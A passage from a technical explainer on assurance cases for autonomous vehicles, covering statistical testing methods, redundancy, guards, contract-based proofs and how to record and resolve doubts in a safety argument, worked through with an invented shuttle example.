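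Choosing when and how to attack is difficult in long simulations because few moments matter. In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning, which trains the simulated drivers to do this by trial and error, using only safety-critical moments. Liu and colleagues credit this line of work with making tests orders of magnitude faster without biasing the result.

The result is unbiased only if the engineers know the real frequencies. If pedestrians turn back twice as often as the model assumes, the calculated risk will be half the true one. The program also has to produce every kind of failure at least sometimes. Liu and colleagues estimate how dangerous a manoeuvre is using a model of human driving instead of the tested vehicle, so their program may generate too few situations that are easy for people but difficult for the software.

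Importance sampling is also much better at measuring failures than at ruling them out. Suppose all 10,000 runs in the shuttle example had been passes. The 5,000 runs in which the pedestrian turned back would put an upper limit of 0.6 in a million encounters on the risk from such cases. But the 5,000 ordinary runs would only limit the failure rate in ordinary encounters to 0.06%. If the engineers had drawn all 10,000 runs at random and all had passed, the limit for all encounters together would have been 0.03%, half that of the accelerated tests. They can avoid the higher limit only by assuming that the shuttle is safe in ordinary encounters. But Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

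### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions, and engineers can use them to estimate how often collisions occur. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to predict floods higher than any on record, provides the formula. For many kinds of data, the share of extreme values that exceed a high threshold by more than *y* is approximately

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

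where *σ* describes the typical size of the excess and *ξ* describes how quickly large excesses become rare. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

Suppose ten of the invented shuttles drive for 250 days, cover 500,000 km and have 10,000 encounters without a collision. In 100 of these encounters, a shuttle stops with less than two metres to spare. The engineers treat these as near misses and measure how far each falls short of two metres, so a collision would be a shortfall of two metres. They find a *σ* of 0.25 metres.

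| Value of *ξ* | Near misses that become collisions | Distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | none | no collisions |
| 0 | about 1 in 3,000 | 15 million km |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 120 | 590,000 km |

If *ξ* is zero, the shuttle is almost four times better than its target, and the engineers have learned this in months instead of 16 years. If *ξ* is 0.2, the shuttle misses the target by a factor of more than six. With only 100 near misses, the margin of error for *ξ* is about ±0.2, so the data are compatible with all three rows.

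The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when a shuttle brakes a little too late. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the shuttle does not brake at all. Such a failure may cause a collision without any near misses beforehand, and the extrapolation would not account for it.

### Starting from prior confidence

The example of the 1,000 teams showed that what a clean record means depends on how good the shuttle was likely to be before the tests. Bayesian statistics accounts for this by combining test results with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before testing. When there are almost no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and engineers can seldom justify a complete prior.

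Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. Zhao and colleagues ask engineers to state how confident they are that the vehicle meets an engineering goal much stricter than the claim they want to support. The engineers must also state a lower limit on any vehicle's failure rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

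When there have been no failures, this worst case is easy to describe. If the vehicle misses its goal, it is only just too dangerous for the claim, because a much more dangerous vehicle would soon have had an accident. Let *ε* be the rate in the goal, *p* the rate in the claim, and *θ* the prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal. For 95% confidence in the claim, the odds have to rise from *θ*/(1 − *θ*) to 19 to 1. Every accident-free mile makes the good vehicle a little more likely, and the required distance is

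*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles autonomous vehicles must drive without a death to support the claim that they match the American road death rate. The calculation depends on the prior confidence that the vehicles meet a goal 100 times stricter than that rate. If this confidence is 90%, the vehicles must drive 69 million miles. If it is only 10%, they must drive 476 million miles, well above the 275 million required by the classical calculation.

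Under the same assumptions, the invented shuttle would need 2.9 million collision-free km if prior confidence is 90%, and 20 million km if it is 10%. Ten shuttles could drive 2.9 million km in four years. The method saves driving only if prior confidence is above about 50%, and at 95% it requires no driving because the engineers already have the confidence they need. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method can make testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high.

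Much of the case therefore depends on the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation, from checks of simple backup systems, or from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. The shuttle's simulations cannot rule out a collision rate 1,200 times the target, so they cannot justify 90% confidence in a rate one-hundredth of the target. If the engineers instead choose a number because it makes the required driving feasible, an assessor who looks only at the kilometres will not see this. The method does prevent another kind of overconfidence, since no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal.

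It can also require far more miles after a failure than a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. In one example with a single death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the claim needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for that Bayesian calculation.

Software updates can also require many more miles of testing. Suppose a manufacturer releases a new version after a vehicle has completed its 69 million miles. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, they need no more miles. If they are 99% certain, they need another 19 million, and if they are 80% certain, 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the engineers were 90% confident that the old version met its goal, but are only 80% certain that the new one is no worse.

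### Weighting errors by how often situations occur

The methods above treat the vehicle as a closed box. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, instead estimate how reliable its neural network is. They divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell *i*, they estimate how often inputs fall into it during operation (Op*ᵢ*) and how often the network misclassifies them (*λᵢ*). The probability that the network misclassifies the next input is then

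*λ* = Op₁*λ*₁ + Op₂*λ*₂ + …

The set of operational frequencies is called the operational profile. In the paper's main example, each input is a point in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network's average error rate across the cells is 0.30%, but it rises to 0.49% when the cells are weighted by the operational profile, because the network makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where most inputs fall.

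Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. One is that the data reflect real operation, which they admit is often untrue because developers deliberately collect similar numbers of examples of each kind. Another concerns cells without data, where nobody knows the correct answer, so the method takes a vote among the network's answers for random points in the cell. If the shuttle's detector mistook nearly every input in such a cell for a van, the method would treat "van" as correct and find almost no errors there. The 97.5% upper limit in the example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, but it does not account for the possibility that one of the assumptions is wrong.

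Camera images have too many cells to examine every one. For two standard sets of small images, Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the frequencies from these and test a random sample of cells. The result is still an error rate per image, and the shuttle's engineers would have to work out what it means for a whole encounter.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use larger units, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested a detector on a public set of driving images:

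| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure doesn't show the poor result in fog or how little evidence there is for it. When Herd and colleagues weight the situations by how often they occur, they get the same 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as when they pool all the images. The extra uncertainty comes from rare situations with few observations and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. "Uncertainty" here means the share of the estimate that still depends on the starting assumption, not a margin of error.

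Engineers can use these results to decide whether to collect more images in fog or keep the vehicle off the road in those conditions. But Herd and colleagues assume a constant failure rate within each situation, although failures may cluster, for example around people in dark clothing at night. They also count a missed person in the distance the same as one directly ahead. Adding more conditions soon produces too many situations to test, and the method cannot account for situations that nobody has defined. Like Dong and colleagues' method, *CUBICS* improves the estimate from the tests engineers already have but does not reduce the number of runs the shuttle needs.

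### A licence test and a crash rate for the same software

Liu and colleagues propose that independent testers give autonomous vehicles two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test, like a driving test for people, checks fixed skills such as reacting to a car that cuts in. The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in simulated traffic.

Cases in the competency test are graded by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a crash, compared with how hard human drivers brake. The test excludes trivial and impossible cases and draws more heavily on difficult ones. The vehicle drives each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

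Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in a simulation of a test site in Michigan. The program passed 6 of 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian on a crossing, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them 79% of the time. The shuttle's engineers would have reason to worry about that difference, because people who step out from behind a parked van are not using a crossing.

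In the crash-rate test, the program drove about 3,500 laps of a route through the simulated site. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. That rate is so high that even large errors in the method would hardly change the conclusion that the program was not ready for public roads. For a vehicle close to the human rate, a twofold error could determine whether it passes.

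The same laps revealed faults that the testers had not been looking for. In one roundabout, the program replanned its path when another car came slightly too close, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, the program stopped at a green light for a car on the side road because its predictions did not account for that car's red light.

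The crash rate does not reflect perception errors, because the program received the true positions of all objects. It also depends on the simulated traffic. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. However, the method adjusts how often these drivers make mistakes until their crashes resemble real ones, so the agreement is only weak evidence that they would react realistically to a driverless car. The software is older than the publication date suggests, since *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) already describes the demonstration on the real test track.

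On that track, a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. If the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of 26%, and five passes on one skill would be compatible with a failure rate of 45% for that skill. Liu and colleagues present these runs only as a demonstration of the procedure.

The full competency test is meant to give 95% confidence with only a few dozen cases per skill. It relies on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and in the cut-in example, the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case is set to zero. This is reasonable for braking on a dry road, but a neural network may fail on an image nearly identical to one it handles correctly, so the assumption ignores failures that the test should detect.

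### Three uses of a passed test

The dispute over what passed tests show is partly a dispute over what tests are for. Engineers can use them to measure risk, to search for faults, or to set a minimum that every vehicle has to meet. The same 3,000 passes lead to different conclusions about the shuttle:

| Purpose | How engineers choose the scenarios | Conclusion from 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring risk | at random, in their real proportions | In simulation, the shuttle fails in at most 0.1% of encounters. |
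| Searching for faults | wherever failure seems most likely | This search found no further faults. |
| Setting a minimum | from a fixed list, the same for every vehicle | The shuttle copes with the situations on the list. |

The argument for measuring risk is that only a rate can be compared with the top claim. Op den Camp and de Gelder add that road authorities need results they can explain to politicians and the public, who are familiar with the idea of risk. The objection is that the numbers needed are impractical to obtain, as the 37 years of track tests show. An approximate rate can still be enough to reject a vehicle, as with Autoware.Universe.

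Searching for faults makes vehicles safer but doesn't produce a failure rate. The heavy-rain test led to a lower speed limit for the shuttle, although nobody knew exactly how often it would have crashed. Dong and colleagues treat searching for faults and assessing reliability as distinct types of testing, and mixing them gives misleading results. Suppose the engineers find ten failures in 3,000 runs, fix them, repeat the same runs and get 3,000 passes. Because they changed the shuttle to pass these runs, they cannot use the 0.1% limit and need to test on new ones.

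Repeating the test series with new runs until one has no failures does not give sound evidence of safety either. A shuttle that fails 0.1% of its runs has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If the engineers respond to each failed series with changes that don't lower the failure rate, the shuttle still has a better than even chance of completing a series without a failure within 14 attempts. The safety case therefore has to report the failed series as well.

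A fixed minimum requires few resources and is easy to understand. It suits rules with a clear limit. Op den Camp and de Gelder give the example of a required following distance, which testers can check in many situations and mark as a pass or a fail. For a general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, they also want an argument supported by quantified evidence.

Passing a fixed minimum test is weaker evidence of safety for a shuttle than passing a driving test is for a person. A driving examiner sees only half an hour of driving, but knows that people who can stop for a pedestrian in a blue coat can also stop for one in a red coat. The shuttle's detector may not recognize both. Developers who know the list of test situations can also tune the shuttle to it. Failing such a test is therefore much more informative than passing it. A shuttle that hits pedestrians in the listed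 situations should not carry passengers, but one that passes may still be 1,000 times more dangerous than its top claim allows.

The shuttle's engineers have reason to do all three kinds of testing, with separate scenarios for each, but their tests still do not support a claim of one collision per 3.85 million km. They can report the total of one in 3,100 km with the assumptions behind it, and start with a short trial under a weaker claim. To support the original claim, they need evidence from outside scenario testing, such as proof that a simpler system will stop the shuttle when the detector fails.

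## Reducing the reliance on tests through design and proof

The tests of the invented shuttle cannot rule out a collision rate about 1,200 times its target. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone is not enough for any critical system, with or without machine learning. Airliners are allowed about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without one, so showing by testing alone that an airliner meets this limit would take about 115,000 years.

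Aircraft meet this standard because engineers understand the design well enough to be confident, before testing, that it contains no critical faults. Given that confidence, they can use conservative Bayesian inference to show that a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure will probably run for another 10*n* without one. The operator can therefore test for long enough to justify the first year of service, then use that year's record to justify the next. Ten of the invented shuttles would drive 730,000 km in their first year, so 73,000 km without a collision might be enough to begin service, which would take the ten shuttles about five weeks to drive.

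The shuttle's engineers cannot have this prior confidence in a trained detector, so from the dependability perspective they should protect the shuttle with simpler systems.

From the trustworthiness perspective, an AMLAS argument, for example, can partly assure the detector itself. Mathematical proofs are little help here because they work only for small neural networks, and a pedestrian detector is too large and has no formal specification to prove anything against. The dependability perspective also has a weakness, because whatever protects the shuttle must perceive the street too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perceiving the street is difficult without machine learning and that both perspectives are needed. They place each assurance case on a spectrum according to how much its argument relies on the system's learned components.

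The position on that spectrum should depend on the target. At 20 km/h, one collision per 3.85 million km is about one every 190,000 hours, roughly 5,000 times less demanding than the airliner standard. Partial assurance of the detector is therefore more useful for the shuttle than for an aircraft.

### Guards and micro-ODDs

A guard is a simpler system that monitors the main one and can override it. One kind checks each planned action against the runtime world model and rejects any that would bring the shuttle too close to a pedestrian. Engineers can build this guard with conventional methods, but it will not stop the shuttle from hitting a pedestrian the detector has missed.

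Bloomfield and Rushby see two options. Engineers can try to assure the runtime world model, perhaps through predictive processing, in which the model predicts what the sensors will report. Or they can give the guard a separate model that is simple enough to assure. Automatic emergency braking takes the second approach, using a simple sensor such as radar and control laws derived from the vehicle's physics. Engineers can assure it strongly within a micro-ODD, a very narrow set of operating conditions such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

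For the invented shuttle, the guard could be a radar that brakes for any object in a strip of road ahead, without classifying it. The strip's width determines how well it works. The shuttle is two metres wide and passes one metre from the parked vans, and at 8 m/s it covers 5.3 metres while a pedestrian crosses that gap. If the guard takes half a second to apply the brakes on a dry road, the engineers have these options for a pedestrian who appears 12 metres ahead:

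| Strip | Speed beside parked vehicles | Result if the detector misses her | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m wide | 8 m/s | The shuttle hits her at 19 km/h. | few false alarms |
| 4 m wide | 8 m/s | The shuttle stops 3.3 m before her. | many false alarms |
| 2 m wide | 5 m/s | The shuttle stops 4.3 m before her. | slower trips |

The wide strip includes everyone who is loading a van or getting out of a car. If the shuttle passes one such person every 2 km, the guard will brake hard 100 times a day, endangering passengers and the traffic behind. The third option avoids this. Because the route is fixed, conventional software can look up the parking bays on a map and slow the shuttle without machine learning, but trips past parked vehicles then take 60% longer.

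A guard also protects the shuttle only within its micro-ODD, so this one does nothing about a car that hits the shuttle from the side. The engineers could add guards for other situations, but running all of them at once would cause more false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a selector that activates only the appropriate guards. It would probably need machine learning to recognise the situation, but they consider this task simple enough for the trustworthiness perspective to provide adequate assurance.

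### Defence in depth

Engineers can make emergency stops rarer by placing another safety system between the main system and the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard would brake hard at the last moment. A safety system with its own, simpler world model could instead treat the object as a possible hazard and have the car change lanes early.

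The safety system also uses machine learning, so from the dependability perspective nobody can assure its model. In the assurance case, however, it only has to reduce how often the guard must act, not ensure safety. The engineers still have to develop all the layers together, because a safety system that brakes for every cardboard box would be as disruptive as an oversensitive guard.

A guard could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If it covered every kind of collision in the shuttle's risk total, the shuttle could meet its target with a guard that failed in one in 1,200 of the cases where the main system fails. The engineers could support that failure rate with about 3,700 track runs without a failure, which would take about seven months at 25 runs a day, compared with 37 years for the shuttle without a guard.

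But those runs have to represent the situations in which the main system fails, and the engineers have no list of these. If the detector fails mostly in heavy rain and the guard's sensor also works badly in rain, 3,700 runs on a dry track will make the guard look much better than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but they note that it is difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular case, and by how much.

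### BMW's hundredfold saving

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW developed and validated a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Their method starts with hazardous scenarios, such as a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane. For each one, they set a limit on the risk, design a redundant system and measure how its parts perform on the road and on a test track. They combine the measurements in a Bayesian network and simulate the remaining risk. If it is too high, they look for the variables that contribute most to it and change the design.

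In an example with illustrative numbers, the simulated rate of severe injuries was about seven times the limit for the whole system. The main cause was the car's speed, because the sensors detected a stopped vehicle later when the car drove faster. The remedy was to limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

In the same example, the car must not hit the stopped vehicle more than once in two million encounters. Testing the whole car against this limit would not have been practical, because engineers would have to stage about two million successful encounters on a track. Werling and colleagues instead use three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar. Each channel requests emergency braking on its own, and the car brakes if at least two request it.

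A simpler example shows how this saves data. Three sensors observe 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them. The estimated failure probability of each is

(failures + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If they fail independently, this happens with a probability of about

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 11 in a million

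Without knowing how the system works inside, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so redundancy reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

This saving was calculated, not measured on BMW's car. Werling and colleagues warn that their examples sacrifice some realism, and they assume independence only for a first analysis. Their figures are average estimates, which are less strict than the 95% limits in the shuttle's safety case.

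### When channels fail together

Suppose that the invented shuttle has three such channels, and that each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, the vote fails about three times in a million encounters. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a common cause that affects all three. These common failures alone occur 50 times in a million. The other 95% add

3 × 0.00095² ≈ 2.7 in a million

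so the total is about 53 in a million, almost 18 times as many as with independent channels. The engineers have allowed the detector about one failure in 60,000 encounters, or 17 in a million. Three independent channels meet this limit easily, but with 5% common failures they exceed it by a factor of three.

Changing the voting rule would not help much. If any single channel could trigger the brakes, the shuttle would still miss 50 pedestrians in a million. It would also brake on empty road far more often. If each channel independently gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 stretches of empty road, the shuttle would brake on about 3,000 stretches in a million instead of three.

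The system stays within the limit only if common failures make up no more than about 1.4% of each channel's failures, or one in 73,000 encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 220,000 encounters without a common failure, whereas testing the voted system as a whole would take only 180,000. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if evidence for independence comes from a source other than testing, such as the physics of the sensors.

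That evidence is hard to get from neural networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that networks trained for the same vision task can make errors on the same inputs, even when their training data, architecture and training are separate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional handwritten digits reduced the overlap more, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. Engineers therefore cannot assume that networks are independent just because different teams trained them. Digits are far simpler than streets, so the experiments do not show how large the overlap would be between a camera and a radar.

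Werling and colleagues agree that common causes can defeat redundancy. For example, radar and lidar may both fail to separate a stationary object from its background, and a wet road can impair both the steering and the emergency braking that should make up for a steering failure. They say the usual formula for common failures is difficult to apply because its parameters must come from rare events. They prefer to identify the causes and include them in the Bayesian network. A factor with a weak effect on each channel still belongs in the network if it affects several of them.

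Well-designed experiments make this search more efficient. In another example, engineers investigate four factors that could shorten a sensor's detection distance: the other vehicle's position, its angle, the car's own speed, and rain. Changing one factor at a time takes 100 runs and misses the effect of the angle. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values takes 96 runs, reveals that effect and shows that it depends on speed. The data are simulated, but the advantage is general, because changing factors together can expose a weakness that no single factor causes.

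### How ScenicProver combines tests and proofs

Engineers can also split the argument into parts and prove some of them. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool for this, which builds on the scenario language Scenic. Its users work through six steps:

1. They describe the environment as a Scenic program, which gives each possible scene a probability.
2. They divide the system into components and list the inputs and outputs of each. A component can be readable code or a black box such as a neural network.
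3. They write a contract for each component, made up of an assumption and a guarantee. Whenever the assumption holds, the guarantee must hold too. One contract requires full braking as the next command whenever the measured distance falls below a limit.
4. They supply evidence for each contract. Simulated tests give a lower limit on the probability that it holds, at a stated confidence. For simple code, they can write a proof that the program Lean checks line by line. They can also assume a contract and state how probable they think it is.
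5. The tool combines the contracts. If two components keep theirs with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both do so with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.
6. The tool generates an assurance case as a tree of text, from the top claim down to each test, proof and assumption.

The formula in step 5 adds the failure probabilities as if the two components never failed together, so it remains valid however their failures are related, unlike the calculation for three independent channels. ScenicProver multiplies the confidence levels of the pieces of evidence, which assumes that the pieces are independent. This matters little here, because two contracts at 99.9% confidence give 99.8% with or without that assumption.

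When developers change one component, they need to renew only the evidence for that component, provided the contracts stay the same. This would help the shuttle's engineers whenever they update the detector.

### Two case studies

In the first case study, a simulated car has to stay more than five metres behind another car. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate unless it rains or snows. They assume nothing about the camera.

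A Lean proof confirms that if two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the third may be. Both sensors meet their conditions in 35% of the scenes, so the team did not simulate these and spent eight hours testing the other 65%. The team concluded that the distance is accurate in at least 95.59% of all scenes. The brakes are assumed to work with 99% probability, which lowers the figure for the whole system to 94.59%.

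| Case study | Share of scenes covered by proof | Lower limit without the proof | Lower limit with the proof | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The gain for the car should be treated with caution. When Vin and colleagues tested all kinds of scenes, the measured distance was wrong in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. With the proof, it was wrong in 197 of 5,519 cases, or 3.6%, but 1,876 of the 5,519 were scenes counted as passes without a simulation. Both rates describe the same car in the same environment, so they should be about equal if the sensors behaved as assumed. The difference is far too large to be chance. The larger number of scenes accounts for only about half a percentage point of the three-point gain. One possible explanation is that the simulated sensors would have broken their guarantees in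 some of the scenes the team skipped. Engineers who use this method should simulate a sample of those scenes to check.

The drone gives clearer evidence. It has to fly along a wall in the wind, staying at least a metre from the wall and the floor, and keep approaching a surface that is still far away. In eight hours, the team simulated 1,752 flights without using the proof. With the proof, the team could count 3,718 flights, although it simulated only 1,738. The drone never failed in either analysis, so the additional flights lowered the upper limit on its failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%.

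One would expect a proof that covers half of the scenes to roughly halve the number of simulated runs. To reduce that number by a factor of 100, a proof would have to cover 99% of the scenes.

The percentages are also conditional on several things:

- The sensors and brakes must perform as assumed. With brakes that work only 99% of the time, even perfect sensors could not raise the result for the car above 99%.
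- The Scenic program must contain the right scenes in the right proportions.
- The car ahead must not slow down faster than a set limit. If it hits a wall and stops dead, the contract's assumption no longer holds, and the contract counts as fulfilled even if the second car crashes into it.
- The simulator must match reality. Vin and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The car also has no learned detector. Its "camera" reading is the true distance plus random noise, so the study does not show how well the method works for a neural network that misses a person in a dark coat in every frame.

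Writing the proofs may now be less of an obstacle. The team spent significant time writing the car's proofs by hand, while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof the same way, so a mistake by the AI tool cannot make a false statement pass as proven. But Lean does not check whether a contract expresses what the engineers intended, so the semantic gap remains.

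### What the shuttle's engineers still have to assume

Each method removes some of the testing but adds an assumption:

| Method | What the engineers no longer have to show by testing | What they have to assume or support in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | that the detector almost never fails | The guard works when the detector fails, and its false alarms do little harm. |
| Three channels with a vote | that any single channel is extremely reliable | The channels rarely fail for the same reason. |
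| Contracts and proofs | every combination of component behaviour | The contracts hold on the street and together cover the hazard. |

The engineers could prove that the invented shuttle stops for anyone who appears at least nine metres ahead on a dry road. The proof would depend on two contracts, one that braking starts within half a second and one that the shuttle then slows by at least 6.9 metres per second squared. It would replace all simulated runs that differ only in the pedestrian's distance, but it would not show that the detector reports the pedestrian in time. The engineers would still need about 180,000 encounters without a failure to support the detector's contract, so the hardest part of the test programme is unchanged.

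The methods also differ in how much they depend on the environment model. The shuttle's model does not contain electric scooters, so a Scenic program based on it would never generate one, and the engineers would have no figure for how often all three channels miss a rider. A radar guard does not need to recognise a scooter to brake for it. The guard is therefore the most useful of the three methods for road users missing from the model, as long as they cross the strip of road it monitors and its radar can detect them.

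## Writing the argument and looking for its flaws

The engineers of the hypothetical shuttle have a stopping-distance formula, two speed limits, thousands of test runs and a list of things they could not test. A reviewer who receives these as separate documents cannot tell which claim depends on which result, so the engineers have to show this in a written argument. They also have to state the assumption behind each step, because a wrong assumption can make a claim false even when all the evidence for it is correct.

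### The shuttle's argument in outline

One branch of the case concerns pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles:

- Claim 1: The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle 9 to 30 metres ahead.
  - Assumption: A separate argument covers pedestrians who appear closer.
  - Claim 1.1: The shuttle drives at no more than 8 m/s, and at no more than 5 m/s in heavy rain and until the road has dried.
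    - Evidence: tests of the speed control and the rain sensor.
    - Assumption: The sensor recognises every wet road on the route.
  - Claim 1.2: Braking starts within 0.5 seconds of the pedestrian's appearance, or within 1 second in heavy rain.
    - Evidence: the delays measured in simulation and on the track.
    - Assumption: The detector is no slower on the street than in these runs.
  - Claim 1.3: At these speeds and delays, the shuttle stops within nine metres.
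    - Evidence: the stopping-distance formula, and brake tests on dry and wet tracks.
    - Assumption: Friction is at least 0.66 on a dry road and 0.32 on a wet one.

Claim 1.2 is the weakest part of this branch. The runs used as evidence for it cannot rule out a failure rate far above the limit in the top claim, so the engineers should mark Claim 1.2 as only partly supported.

Under each piece of evidence, the reviewer needs a record of the individual runs. Suppose the developers install a new version of the detector and repeat a test:

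| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | 1.2, for heavy rain |
| Environment model | version 4, in which rain lengthens the delay and lowers friction |
| Scenario | an adult steps out 12 metres ahead; heavy rain, friction 0.4, shuttle at 5 m/s |
| Test oracle | braking starts within 1 second; fixed on 3 March |
| Bench and software | simulator with the detailed brake model; detector version 12 |
| Result | braking starts after 1.3 seconds; run on 10 March; fail |

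The shuttle still stops 2.3 metres before the pedestrian's line of travel. If the engineers had recorded only "no collision", the run would look like a success. But with the same delay, the shuttle needs 9.7 metres to stop, so it would hit someone who stepped out nine metres ahead. The reviewer can see this only because the engineers recorded the claim and the measured delay.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby designed a stricter way to write such arguments, which they describe in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It keeps the claims, arguments and evidence of CAE but allows only five kinds of step in the argument. For example, one kind splits a claim into parts, and another connects a claim to evidence. Each step has conditions attached, and the writer justifies the step in a side claim. As far as possible, the steps should be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above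 them must be true.

In the shuttle's outline, the side claim would be that speed, delay and friction alone determine the stopping distance. This is false on a hill. If the road slopes down by 5% and friction is at the assumed minimum of 0.66, the shuttle needs about 9.4 metres to stop from 8 m/s in the dry. Claim 1.3 can therefore fail even though the formula is correct for a level road and every brake test on the track succeeded.

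A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The slope is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A recording of the shuttle failing to stop for someone ten metres ahead would be a rebutting defeater. *Assurance 2.0* recommends that authors look for both kinds, and even write counter-cases that argue for the opposite of their own claims.

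*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and distinguishes three ways to deal with a defeater. For the shuttle, the engineers could:

- defeat it, with a survey showing that the road beside the parking bays is level;
- mitigate it, by lowering the speed limits on the hill to 7.5 m/s in the dry and 4.5 m/s in the wet, which keeps the stopping distance below nine metres;
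- accept it as a residual doubt, if the slope is so short that it hardly affects the risk.

If the engineers can neither remove nor reduce a significant doubt, the case has failed. Otherwise they can aim for indefeasible confidence, which means that no unresolved doubt could change the decision about the top claim. They still cannot be certain, because they may have overlooked something or misjudged how much a residual doubt matters.

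Assurance 2.0 also has theories, which are reusable pieces of argument that experts can check once and engineers can then apply to many systems. A theory of stopping distances could require values for speed, delay, friction and slope. An operator in another town would have to state the slope of the streets there, even if nobody had thought to consider it. But if a theory omits something, every case that uses it has the same flaw.

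Rushby explains on his page at SRI, a Californian research institute, that reviewers should judge the reasoning by logic and the evidence by what people can know about the real system. A mathematical proof about the shuttle's braking software counts as evidence, because somebody still has to show that the proof applies to the version in the shuttle and that the specification matches what the designers intended.

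To judge how much a piece of evidence contributes, Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures. One of them, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

log [P(claim | evidence) / P(claim)]

The degree of confirmation is zero if the evidence leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that the shuttle's brakes are good or bad. Good brakes pass a wet-track test 95% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the brakes are good from 50% to 95%. A signed maintenance form is much weaker evidence. If the depot signs one for 99% of good brakes and 90% of bad ones, the form raises the probability only from 50% to 52%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that practitioners have to decide for themselves how much confirmation is enough.

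### Counting and recording doubts

An older proposal by Goodenough and colleagues measures confidence by counting defeaters. If the engineers have found five and resolved three, they report 3|5, which does not mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), confidence rises as the engineers resolve each defeater, but the method does not define by how much.

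The count is easy to inflate. If the shuttle's engineers add 15 trivial doubts, such as whether somebody misspelled the street name, and resolve them all, 3|5 becomes 18|20. The two doubts still open may be the ones about the hill and the simulator's false passes.

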